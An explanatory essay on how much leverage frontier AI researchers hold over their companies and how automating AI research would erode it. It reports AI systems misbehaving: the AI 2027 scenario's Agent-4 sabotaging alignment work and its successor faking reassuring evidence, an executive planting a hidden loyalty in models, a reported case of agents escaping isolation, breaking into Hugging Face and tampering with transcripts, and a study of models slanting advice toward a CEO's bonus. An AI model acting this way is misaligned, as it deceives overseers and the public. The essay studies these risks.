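# Frontier AI researchers' leverage over their companies, and what becomes of it when AI research is automated

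## What gives AI researchers leverage over their companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They depend on researchers to design, train and test those models, which gives researchers some say in what the companies do. If a researcher whose work a company needs refuses to do it, the company can argue, offer more money, change its plans or look for somebody else, all of which require time, money or compromise. Leverage here means the power to change a company's decision because refusing, leaving or speaking out would harm the company. But the same companies are trying to build AI systems that do AI research themselves, which raises the question of how much a refusal would matter once they no longer need the researchers' work.

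In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), the writer Garrison Lovely argued that researchers are irreplaceable for now, so some can command billion-dollar pay packages, but that they are working to make themselves obsolete. If they succeed, he expects them to lose their leverage first and everyone else to lose theirs afterwards. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes a later stage in which researchers only watch while AI systems do the research. Whether Lovely's prediction is right depends partly on the kind of leverage, since automation would erode some kinds faster than others.

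Frontier AI researchers are few. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* (International Business Times). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the staff of Google DeepMind's London office, home to much of Google's research and development, at 1,200. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). These figures overstate the number of researchers because they count all staff, but they also leave out most of OpenAI. A few thousand researchers across all the leading companies seems a fair guess. Pay is some indication of how hard they are to replace. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on its 110 staff in a year, mostly on salaries and share awards.

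### Labour, knowledge and voice

Researchers' leverage has three sources. The most obvious is their labour, which they can withhold by stopping work or by leaving, perhaps for a competitor. Steinhorn wrote about DeepMind in December 2026, when its London staff were about to vote on union representation. Employees told her that attrition is a major worry for the personnel department, that the company has had no layoffs in years, and that models change so quickly that a new recruit's training may be out of date before it ends. These employees support the union and have every reason to rate their own bargaining power highly, but the pay figures also suggest that it is high.

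Researchers can also withhold labour without walking out. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that some DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. According to *The Guardian*, as quoted by Lovely, the strikers would carry on with less significant updates so that managers would not notice. That could work only while managers have no good way to tell what a researcher's best effort would have produced. A company with AI agents able to attempt the same task could compare their results with the researcher's.

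Researchers can also use what they know as leverage, without withholding any work. They see test results, internal disputes and a model's behaviour in training well before the public sees anything, and they can take this knowledge to a regulator or a newspaper. Sofia Liguori, a physicist who resigned from DeepMind because she believed its military contracts lacked proper human oversight of automated killing, also made public the company's employment agreement for researchers. It contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend these clauses retroactively, and she credits Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn's account comes from Liguori and the organisers, so the company may have had other reasons, but firms seldom reopen signed contracts in their staff's favour without pressure.

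Another source of leverage is voice, the influence that researchers have because managers want them content. Managers may listen without being threatened, because they respect a colleague's judgement or because an unhappy office is bad for recruitment. Voice also gets some of its force from the other two sources, since a manager who hears a complaint knows that the person complaining might leave or talk to a journalist. Staff say DeepMind's managers have been "timid" with the organisers, especially since Liguori's disclosures. The company has still argued that a union may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies its members work on.

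Automation directly weakens the leverage researchers get from their labour. If AI systems can do the research, a company loses little when a researcher stops work. The organisers at DeepMind also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. This right would protect the refuser's conscience at any level of automation, but it would delay a project only if no other person or AI system could take over the task.

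Automation indirectly affects the leverage researchers get from what they know. A disclosure can harm a company just as much when the person making it is replaceable, but automation may leave researchers with less to disclose. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, there will be fewer outputs that humans can read, and less time to read them. They worry that companies would find it harder to notice and prevent harms. Would-be whistleblowers would also have less to report, because they cannot disclose what no human has looked at.

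Voice also suffers indirectly, because managers lose one of their reasons to keep researchers happy, though they might still care about reputation or decency. The belief that researchers are replaceable could start to weaken their voice even before it is true. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the time to unionise is now, before companies start to claim that automation can replace researchers too.

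### Withdrawal cost

The labour part of leverage can be put as a number. Call the share of research progress that a company would lose if its researchers stopped work its withdrawal cost:

withdrawal cost = 1 − (progress without the researchers ÷ progress with them)

Suppose that a company's researchers and AI systems together make 12 units of progress in a year, and that the AI systems alone would make 3. The withdrawal cost is 1 − 3/12, or 75%, and the company would need four years to make one year's progress without its researchers. Now suppose the AI systems improve until the company makes 40 units a year with its researchers and 30 without them. The withdrawal cost falls to 25%, and a year's progress would take sixteen months without the researchers. The company depends less on its researchers even though they add slightly more progress than before (10 units a year instead of 9). A four-month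 delay may still hurt a company in a close race, but it is a much weaker threat than a three-year delay.

The formula assumes that all the researchers stop together and stay out long enough for work already under way to run out. A company will usually lose far less if only one person leaves, and it will lose less than the formula suggests if it can hire replacements quickly. Even if the withdrawal cost were zero, researchers would still have the leverage that comes from their knowledge and from any part of voice that does not rest on the threat to leave.

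Outsiders must infer a company's withdrawal cost, because no company has an obvious reason to send its researchers home to measure it. Neither revenue per employee nor the share of code written by AI measures it directly. Anthropic's revenue per employee exceeded $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's stock-market filing, takes as a sign of how much each employee counts. But this figure is an average over all employees, and it depends mostly on how well the existing models sell. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports from the same filing that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 90% of code contributions in September 2026. This doesn't imply a withdrawal cost of 10%, because if people decide what code is worth writing, most of that code would never have existed without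 them.

A survey at OpenAI comes closer, although it is about losing AI agents rather than losing researchers. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a series on the use of AI in the company's own research, reports what researchers said they would trade to keep their coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that a team at 60% of its size with agents is worth at least as much as the full team without them. The formula, however, needs what the agents would achieve with no team at all, which the survey did not measure. The answers are also guesses, and people may be more willing to give up hypothetical colleagues than real ones.

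### From writing code to approving a release

How much a company would lose depends on which parts of the work still need researchers. Toner and colleagues begin with the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and divide up computing power, while research engineers write code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. They also cite a small study of AI researchers that sorted the work into six categories, two of which, communication and reading other people's work, belong to both jobs. Sorting the work by how close it comes to a decision is more useful for assessing leverage.

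Coding is furthest from one. It covers writing the programs that put an idea into practice, such as a new training procedure or a tool for cleaning data, and the long process of getting them to work and then making them faster. Participants in the 2025 workshop already saw AI providing most of its value in coding and other engineering tasks.

The next task is running experiments, which typically means training a model with some change and comparing it with a model trained without the change. Somebody has to launch the job on a cluster of chips, monitor it, and restart it if it crashes. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents' success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

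Reviewing results means working out whether an improvement is real or an accident of the test, whether the code did what its writer intended, and whether the model has begun to behave in ways nobody wanted. AI systems now do part of this too. Toner and colleagues describe companies using language models at massive scale to grade answers and filter training data, jobs that once needed human judgement. Researchers' knowledge depends heavily on reviewing results. If a finished model deceives its testers, the person reading the test results will learn of it, but someone who only wrote code for the project may never find out.

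Choosing directions means deciding which questions are worth an experiment. Computing power is limited, so every idea a company pursues leaves less for others. Researchers call skill at this "research taste". A team with poor taste can write excellent code and run hundreds of experiments without learning much, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much a company would lose if its researchers stopped working.

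Authorising means deciding to begin or pause a large training run, or to release a finished model. In its September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stresses that people still set research priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is the company's own description, and it covers two kinds of work that affect leverage differently. Researchers judge ideas, while executives usually approve releases, with evidence and advice from researchers. A company could therefore keep people in charge of every important decision and still need very few researchers, so a promise that humans will remain in control does not guarantee that its staff will keep their leverage.

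If even one essential kind of work needs researchers, a full walkout would still halt progress once the work already in hand ran out. But fewer people might hold that power. Suppose a company once needed a thousand people to write code and now needs fifty to choose research directions. Those fifty would be easier to pay off than a thousand, though they may also find it easier to agree on a demand.

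### Pay in shares

Many of the people with this leverage also own part of the company they might want to restrain, because AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation as equity. OpenAI's stock-based compensation topped $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026), which cites documents that The Information obtained. That is about 40% of the quarter's revenue.

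The two common forms are options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at an exercise price, which the company sets when it grants the option. Its value depends on how far the share price later rises above the exercise price. Options that Anthropic's staff held on 30 September 2026 had an average exercise price of $2.91, and the company priced its shares at $83 when it listed on the stock market late that year. An employee with 10,000 such options could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000, a gain of $800,900 before tax. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 cost 52 cents on average to exercise, so the earliest staff gained more per share. Someone who received options at an exercise price of $83 would gain nothing until the shares rose above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. It has no exercise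 price, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

Equity usually vests over time, which means that it becomes the employee's own in stages, and an employee who leaves early ordinarily forfeits the rest. International Business Times reports $119 billion of paper gains on Anthropic's options at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion still depended mostly on people staying. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that, at the end of June, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units, over an average of about 2.1 years. A recent recruit with a large grant therefore gives up much more by resigning than a veteran who has already earned most of hers.

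Employees who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign or be fired, while those whose wealth is all in unsold shares stand to lose some of it if their own protest brings the share price down. Shares in a private company are harder to sell because they have no public market, but the company can arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff sell shares to investors. In April 2026 Anthropic completed one for nearly 180 million shares at $25.91 each, about $4.66 billion, open to selected shareholders including current and former employees. After a listing, insiders usually face a lock-up, typically three to six months in which they may not sell. Anthropic's terms were looser: eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's annual results.

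Employees' voting power is not proportional to the shares they own, either. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the staff could not outvote them even if every employee agreed. Thezvi explains that the company has also created a class of employee shares that carry votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits, and that staff receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

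## The view that automation turns researchers into onlookers

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed published account of how companies might stop needing their researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left, published it in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its American competitors by three to nine months and is racing a Chinese company called DeepCent.

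The writers meant the scenario as a forecast, but they were more confident in some parts than in others. Eli Lifland, one of the five, told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that they wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions: when AI would take over research, whether it would be misaligned (have goals its makers did not intend), and how far the government would get involved. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. Most of what happens to OpenBrain's employees is detail of this kind, so whether the mechanism behind these events is sound matters more than whether they happen in the months given.

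### OpenBrain's staff in 2027

OpenBrain uses its AI systems for its own research, so each system helps build a better one. The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability out of the same computing power. The multiplier rises from 1.5 at the start of 2026 to 3 by January 2027, when every researcher manages a team of AI agents.

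By then only a small group knows what the newest model can do, so everyone else at the company has little to disclose. A note by Kokotajlo and Lifland in *AI 2027* puts the group at 200 people from OpenBrain plus 50 government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

In March 2027 OpenBrain automates coding. It runs 200,000 copies of a new model, Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was just one of the bottlenecks in research. OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the agents, and it still needs people with research taste, which is harder to train into a model than coding. It takes longer to find out whether an experiment was the right choice than whether a program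 works, and there is less data to learn from.

In May a contract with the US Department of Defense requires security clearances for anyone working on OpenBrain's models. Most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Losing them hurts the company only a little because it has automated so much of the work.

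May is arguably the worst month for researchers' leverage, even though the company still needs some of them. A company that needs a researcher's work has to accept the risk that she will talk to a journalist. Once it no longer needs her work, it can get rid of her before she learns anything more that she could disclose.

By June most people at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their agents, while others watch the performance figures climb on their screens. The best researchers still add something through taste and planning, but when they propose an idea, the agents often report that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers work ever longer hours, in shifts, because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

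In September OpenBrain has Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and the company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. The multiplier reaches 50. The AI Futures Project compares the relationship between these AIs and OpenBrain's humans to the one between OpenBrain and its board of directors. A board can overrule its managers but depends on them for most of what it knows, and OpenBrain's humans likewise supervise work that they can barely follow. But ordinary researchers have less power than this comparison suggests. A board has legal powers, whereas at OpenBrain the executives, and soon the government as well, have the power to shut Agent-4 down.

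### The milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the story, estimates how quickly AI systems would progress from coding to the rest of research, and defines four milestones. The dates below come from the version of the story in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the story | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 (4 in the story) |
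| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the best human AI researcher's whole job | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

Under the full definition, a company has a superhuman coder only if it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same standard for everything a researcher does, including choosing experiments. By definition, a company with such a system has no research task left that a human does better.

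The period between the first two milestones matters most to researchers, because a company then no longer needs them to write code but still needs some of them to decide what to try. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers alone, with no extra computing power, would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one. Their simulation, which accounts for the help AI systems would give along the way, has a median of 0.3 years, or under four months, and a 10% chance that the period lasts longer than about eleven and a half months. The firm FutureSearch combined estimates from four forecasters and got about six and a half months, with a range that ran up to two years.

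Four months would give staff little time to recognise that the period had begun, agree on a demand and carry out a threat before the company had a system that could replace them. If the gap were two years, they might have a chance. Much of the disagreement about whether researchers would keep any bargaining power at this stage is about how hard it is to train research taste.

After that the story moves somewhat faster than the forecast. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

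### What a walkout would cost in June 2027

The scenario gives enough numbers for June to work out a withdrawal cost. The multiplier is 10, and OpenBrain's research would slow by 50% if it removed its humans completely. On the plain reading, a total walkout would bring the multiplier down from 10 to 5:

withdrawal cost = 1 − 5/10 = 50%

So without any researchers, the company makes research progress half as fast, but still about five times as fast as its whole staff could have managed without AI.

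This is easy to confuse with another figure of 5 in the same passage, where the scenario puts OpenBrain's total progress at about 5 times normal with the humans still at work. About half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which grows only at its usual rate, so the average is (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5 times normal. After a walkout it would be (5 + 1)/2, or 3 times normal.

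A withdrawal cost of 50% gives researchers less leverage than it seems to, because a strike threatens a company with delay, and OpenBrain could withstand this delay. Suppose that everyone stays out for a month. OpenBrain makes five months of progress by the pre-automation standard instead of ten, and when the staff come back, it makes up the missing five months in about two weeks. Before automation, a month's strike would have set the company back by close to a month.

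The agents would also keep improving during the strike. In the story, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August. If a strike in June halved the speed of research, it would arrive around October instead. The strikers would have delayed their own replacement by about two months, and after that their absence would hardly matter to the company. A company that expects this has a good reason to refuse every demand and wait.

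Even the 50% figure would overstate most employees' leverage. Since most of them cannot usefully contribute by June, nearly all of the loss would come from the departure of the few researchers whose taste still counts. If only the others walked out, progress might speed up, because some of them are getting in the way.

How much a delay hurts also depends on how close the competition is. DeepCent runs at about half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027. If the same were true in June, a walkout would slow OpenBrain to roughly DeepCent's speed, so its lead would stop growing but would not disappear. The race is tighter in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If one of them also had a multiplier of 10, it would trail OpenBrain by ten months of progress at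 the old pace. During a walkout it would gain five of those every month, so OpenBrain would lose its lead in two months.

That is a much better threat, but the people most likely to walk out might not want to make it. Researchers who stop work because they fear that AI development is moving too fast would hand the lead to a competitor that hasn't stopped, unless the competitor's researchers walked out as well.

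The 50% figure is a weak point. The multipliers rest on surveys of AI researchers and a breakdown of the research process, but the story gives no derivation for the share of progress that humans still contribute in June. The figure also leaves out checking. Agent-3 is good at making poor results look impressive, and humans need several days to double-check what it does in a day. A company without its researchers would keep half its speed but have much less idea whether its results were real, so managers who cared about that would count the loss as more than half.

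### The leak, the vote and the two endings

By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers could hardly hurt the company by refusing to work, but they can still disclose what they know. The alignment researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that look inside the model also suggest it often reasons about deception and AI takeover. The researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. Management is interested but calls the evidence circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

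In October a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*. In Lifland's retelling to Filan, this person quits first, after the company has decided to carry on. The resignation would not have slowed OpenBrain, but the leak leads Congress to subpoena officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and foreign leaders to demand a pause. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government representatives, which takes over the decision about Agent-4.

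OpenBrain's employees also win a concession that month. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with somebody it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. It isn't clear why the government would give way to people whose labour the company could do without. Perhaps it needs their cooperation, or wants to avoid another scandal. But the protest doesn't slow the company down, and the chief executive it protects then proposes a compromise that would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

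Researchers worried about Agent-4 make their case to the committee, and less worried researchers and executives argue against them. The scenario then splits in two. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The leak comes before both votes, so it makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee one. Two of the ten votes change between the endings, and they belong to people who, according to the summary of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, would lose a lot of power by slowing their research.

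In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the worried safety staff have no recourse. They keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones. About ten alignment researchers face 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at sixty times human speed. Its successor, Agent-5, can produce whatever evidence would reassure the oversight committee, including a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts that makes them look harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control of their future.

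Disclosure therefore gives researchers leverage for longer than their labour does, but they eventually lose that leverage too. Disclosure works in October because humans have gathered evidence that they understand and people outside the company can still act on it. By December, AI systems produce most of the evidence, and the officials who might act on a leak trust those systems more than they trust the leaker.

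In the slowdown ending, human labour recovers some of its value. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers and, after catching Agent-4 in a series of lies, shuts it down. The replacement has a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so the company gives up more than two-thirds of its speed. Hundreds more alignment researchers join by January 2028. AI systems still write all the code and do most of the thinking, but the company needs people to read the reports and argue over them because it doesn't fully trust its AIs, even though the AIs are better researchers.

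This suggests a kind of dependence that automation alone would not remove. A company might still need researchers because it wants a human to have checked the work, but only if somebody insists on the check. In the race ending, the same company with the same staff decides it can do without the check.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat of disclosure still has some influence in March 2028. The committee gives both main parties equal access to its best AI system for the presidential election, partly because of an unspoken threat of whistleblowing. A month later, the company's technical staff stare at their screens while AIs slowly tutor them on research that has moved beyond human understanding. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on. So researchers become onlookers even in the hopeful ending, about ten months after most of OpenBrain's staff had stopped being useful.

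### A scenario in which researchers stay useful

Other forecasters have imagined different outcomes. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios that differ in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress and in whether one company or several come to dominate. In "Big AI", a few large firms have agents that can carry out long, complicated tasks but are not perfectly reliable, so humans remain "essential partners rather than obsolete bystanders".

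Agents also still need people in "Plateau", another of the five scenarios, where AI progress runs into technical limits. In one of its two endings, a company called FrontierAI makes an unexpected breakthrough. Competitors soon poach its researchers and learn how it was done, and four months later an open-weight developer, one that publishes its models for anyone to run, has a matching system. The researchers are valuable here because of what they know. OpenBrain's researchers knew such secrets too, but by August 2027 the government is wiretapping the company's employees to prevent leaks, and before long the important ideas come from AI systems.

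CFG and the AI Futures Project agree that AI will do a growing share of research, but they differ over how reliable it will be. If agents make mistakes that only a skilled person notices, researchers keep some leverage no matter how much of the work the agents do. In *AI 2027*, the agents become so reliable at research that the only reason left to keep humans involved is distrust of the agents' goals, which the company can choose to ignore.

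### Objections and revised dates

Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls the scenario the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise, and sets out four requirements for such a short timeline. Fewer critics discuss what happens to the staff, but some of their objections bear on it.

Nobody knows how much better coding would speed up research. Sceptics point out that an ordinary script can already stop a failed experiment or queue up the next one, so it is unclear what a brilliant coding agent would add. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly allow for this in their takeoff forecast. They assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. The fivefold figure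 is a guess. In a December 2025 disclaimer, they conceded that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and argued that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. Measurements of automation inside companies are a better test.

Critics have also objected that the scenario treats ability as a single number, when real AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. If they are right, some staff would remain indispensable for the last tasks to be automated. The usual reply is that each milestone is defined by the weakest skill, so a system does not count as a superhuman AI researcher until it beats the best humans at every part of the job.

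That reply answers the objection, but it changes what the milestone can be used to prove, because researchers become onlookers at that point by definition. The important questions are how long the hardest part would still need people, and how many. For those there is only the estimate of under four months, and those who expect companies to go on needing their researchers mostly dispute that estimate.

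Others complain that in the hopeful ending, the world is saved because a few managers and officials listened slightly more to their safety staff, which seems a feeble safeguard against so large a danger. The AI Futures Project, which recommends neither ending, would partly agree. Lifland told Filan that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. If the team was right, a leak in October 2027 would come too late to do much more than improve the odds of a good outcome.

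The dates have also changed. Lifland said in the same interview that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. They kept 2027 partly because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the whole team still thought it one of the most likely years. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* records that he lengthened his estimates in May 2025 after receiving feedback. A July 2025 note on the scenario's website reports changes that moved the median a year and a half later, and in December the group replaced the model it had used to forecast both the dates and the speed of takeoff.

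The group's 2026 scenario changes the race by starting with several companies, instead of one, competing for the lead by early 2026. This may matter more to researchers than the dates, because a walkout hurts a company most when a competitor is close behind. A later date would give researchers longer to organise while companies still need their coding, but it would not by itself lengthen the few months in which they have only their research taste left to withhold.

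## The view that staff can check their companies only until they are replaced

If researchers lose their leverage, the public may lose something too, because staff can act as a check on the people who run AI companies. Those who worry about this reason in four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to misuse the power of a large organisation needs many other people to do the work.
2. Some of those people can refuse, or can tell outsiders what is happening.
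3. AI systems will become able to do the same work, and they will obey whoever controls them.
4. The people in charge will then have no need of anyone who might refuse, so the check will disappear.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the general form of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about seizing control of countries. Anyone trying to take over a state today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. A small group with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need their consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three developments that would make such a coup easier: AI workforces that are loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the institution or the law, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people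 to the most powerful capabilities.

All of these could begin inside an AI company, which trains the models and controls who uses them first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing checks on the power of companies and states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Their co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so this worry is not limited to the companies' critics.

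### Who would notice a hidden loyalty?

A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally for almost everyone but serves one person's interests when it matters. For example, it might leave a flaw in security software it writes for a ministry, or subtly slant its advice to one of that person's rivals.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wanted to build such a model using human staff. Employees would have to produce training examples that reward the behaviour, add them to a training run, and make sure the finished model passed its safety tests. They would have to repeat this work for the next model, since the company replaces its models often.

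Several people at the company would have a chance to notice a loyalty trained into a model. An engineer might ask where a batch of training examples came from, and a tester might want to know what caused an odd answer. Customers would be much less likely to find out, because they see only the model's answers, which would rarely reveal the loyalty. They might not see the model at all. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that companies may hold back more of what they build to keep an advantage over competitors. Only staff would then be in a position to notice anything.

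Noticing the loyalty is not the same as stopping it. An engineer who refuses to add the examples may only cause her manager to give the task to somebody else. The executive has more to fear from exposure, and that risk grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose that each of them has a 2% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

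1 − 0.98ⁿ

With fifty people who know, this comes to 64%, and with five it is only 10%. The real chances would not be independent, because people are influenced by their colleagues and an executive would choose confidants carefully. The executive could also divide the work so that each person saw only a harmless-looking piece. But the calculation shows why automation might weaken the check long before a company could do without its researchers altogether. If agents generate the examples, launch the run and grade the results, fewer people have to know.

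Automation might also make the loyalty last. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system that helps develop its successors could "poison" them. A deliberately planted loyalty could spread the same way, and the executive would not need anyone's help to plant it again. Chan and colleagues also expect people who take less part in the research to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. An engineer who has not looked closely at a training run for a year may not recognise a suspicious one.

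AI could also help people look for a hidden loyalty, since agents can read every training example, which no human team could do. This would protect the public only if someone other than the executive controlled those agents.

### Would AI workers obey?

The argument assumes that AI workers would do what their controllers want, and an experiment with current models gives this assumption some support. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked models to advise on a company's investment spending while reporting to its CEO. When the CEO's bonus depended on raising current earnings, the models were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment, which raises earnings now but reduces later growth. The effect vanished when the bonus depended on something the decision would not affect.

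The models were not told to look after the CEO, but they worked out how the recommendation would help to meet the bonus target. They dismissed concerns about long-term value, often without treating the bonus as a conflict of interest. So and Imas found that some changes to the models' instructions helped, but generic disclosures of the conflict did not eliminate the effect.

Human subordinates also tell their bosses what they want to hear, and trimming an investment budget is much less serious than helping with a crime. A model that tilts its advice towards the CEO might still refuse to help him deceive a regulator. But the experiment also matters for whistleblowing, because a whistleblower usually needs something to disclose, such as an order or an email. If AI workers serve their superior's interests without being told to, there may be no order to leak.

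AI workers might also disobey, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 works against its makers. Chan and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such agents would be unreliable accomplices for a chief executive, but they would also be a poor substitute for conscientious employees, because their disobedience wasn't a refusal to do harm. AI workers would restore the public's check on companies only if developers trained them to refuse illegitimate orders, as some researchers propose, and if the people in charge could not remove that training.

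### The call to act now

Lovely argues that if staff can check their companies only until AI replaces them, they have reason to use that power soon. He has little faith in company promises that nobody can enforce. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI the company built. The board met once, in 2015. In early 2025 Google dropped the part of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Lovely concludes that staff should make giving in to pressure worse for a company than resisting it.

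One objection is that if a company turns down a military contract, a competitor will take it. Lovely replies that the competitor's staff also have leverage and may not want their work used for mass surveillance, and that people at one company can encourage those at others by setting an example. This reply is plausible where staff across the industry already agree, but weaker if the competitor's employees favour the contract.

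Lovely thinks that AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but he doesn't expect them to turn the companies away from their main aim of building AI that makes human workers obsolete. If staff cannot prevent automation, any concession that depends on the company still needing them will expire once their work is automated. They would do better to use their leverage to secure arrangements that would still bind the company afterwards.

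In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue more generally that some solutions, including agreements to share power once AI surpasses humans, are feasible only if people work on them before AI-driven research takes off. A company still unsure whether it will win the race may also accept limits on the winner that it would reject once ahead.

mhdempsey, in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, a post from early 2026, gives the narrowest deadline. The post is about people who work on AI safety. In mhdempsey's account, safety advocates once hoped that customers, regulators and investors would reward careful companies, but users disliked models that lectured them and the market rewarded speed. That left the staff as the last constraint on the companies. The threat that "we could leave", however, works only while the demand for talent greatly exceeds the supply,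 so that a departure causes a problem the company can't solve in some other way. If AI can do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work, and that share is rising by double digits each year, the threat soon loses its force. mhdempsey guesses that safety talent will stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months.

In the post, mhdempsey also gives a reason for the deadline that has nothing to do with automation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for the stock market, and mhdempsey expected them to care more about their new shareholders and less about keeping researchers happy. When a reader objected that the post didn't justify the twelve-month figure, mhdempsey replied that it was a "barometer", tied mainly to these listings, and that at least one of the two companies would probably be public within a year. Anthropic did list before the end of 2026. But a listing does not necessarily silence staff.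 Google has been public since 2004, and in 2019 it let a Pentagon contract lapse after widespread opposition from employees.

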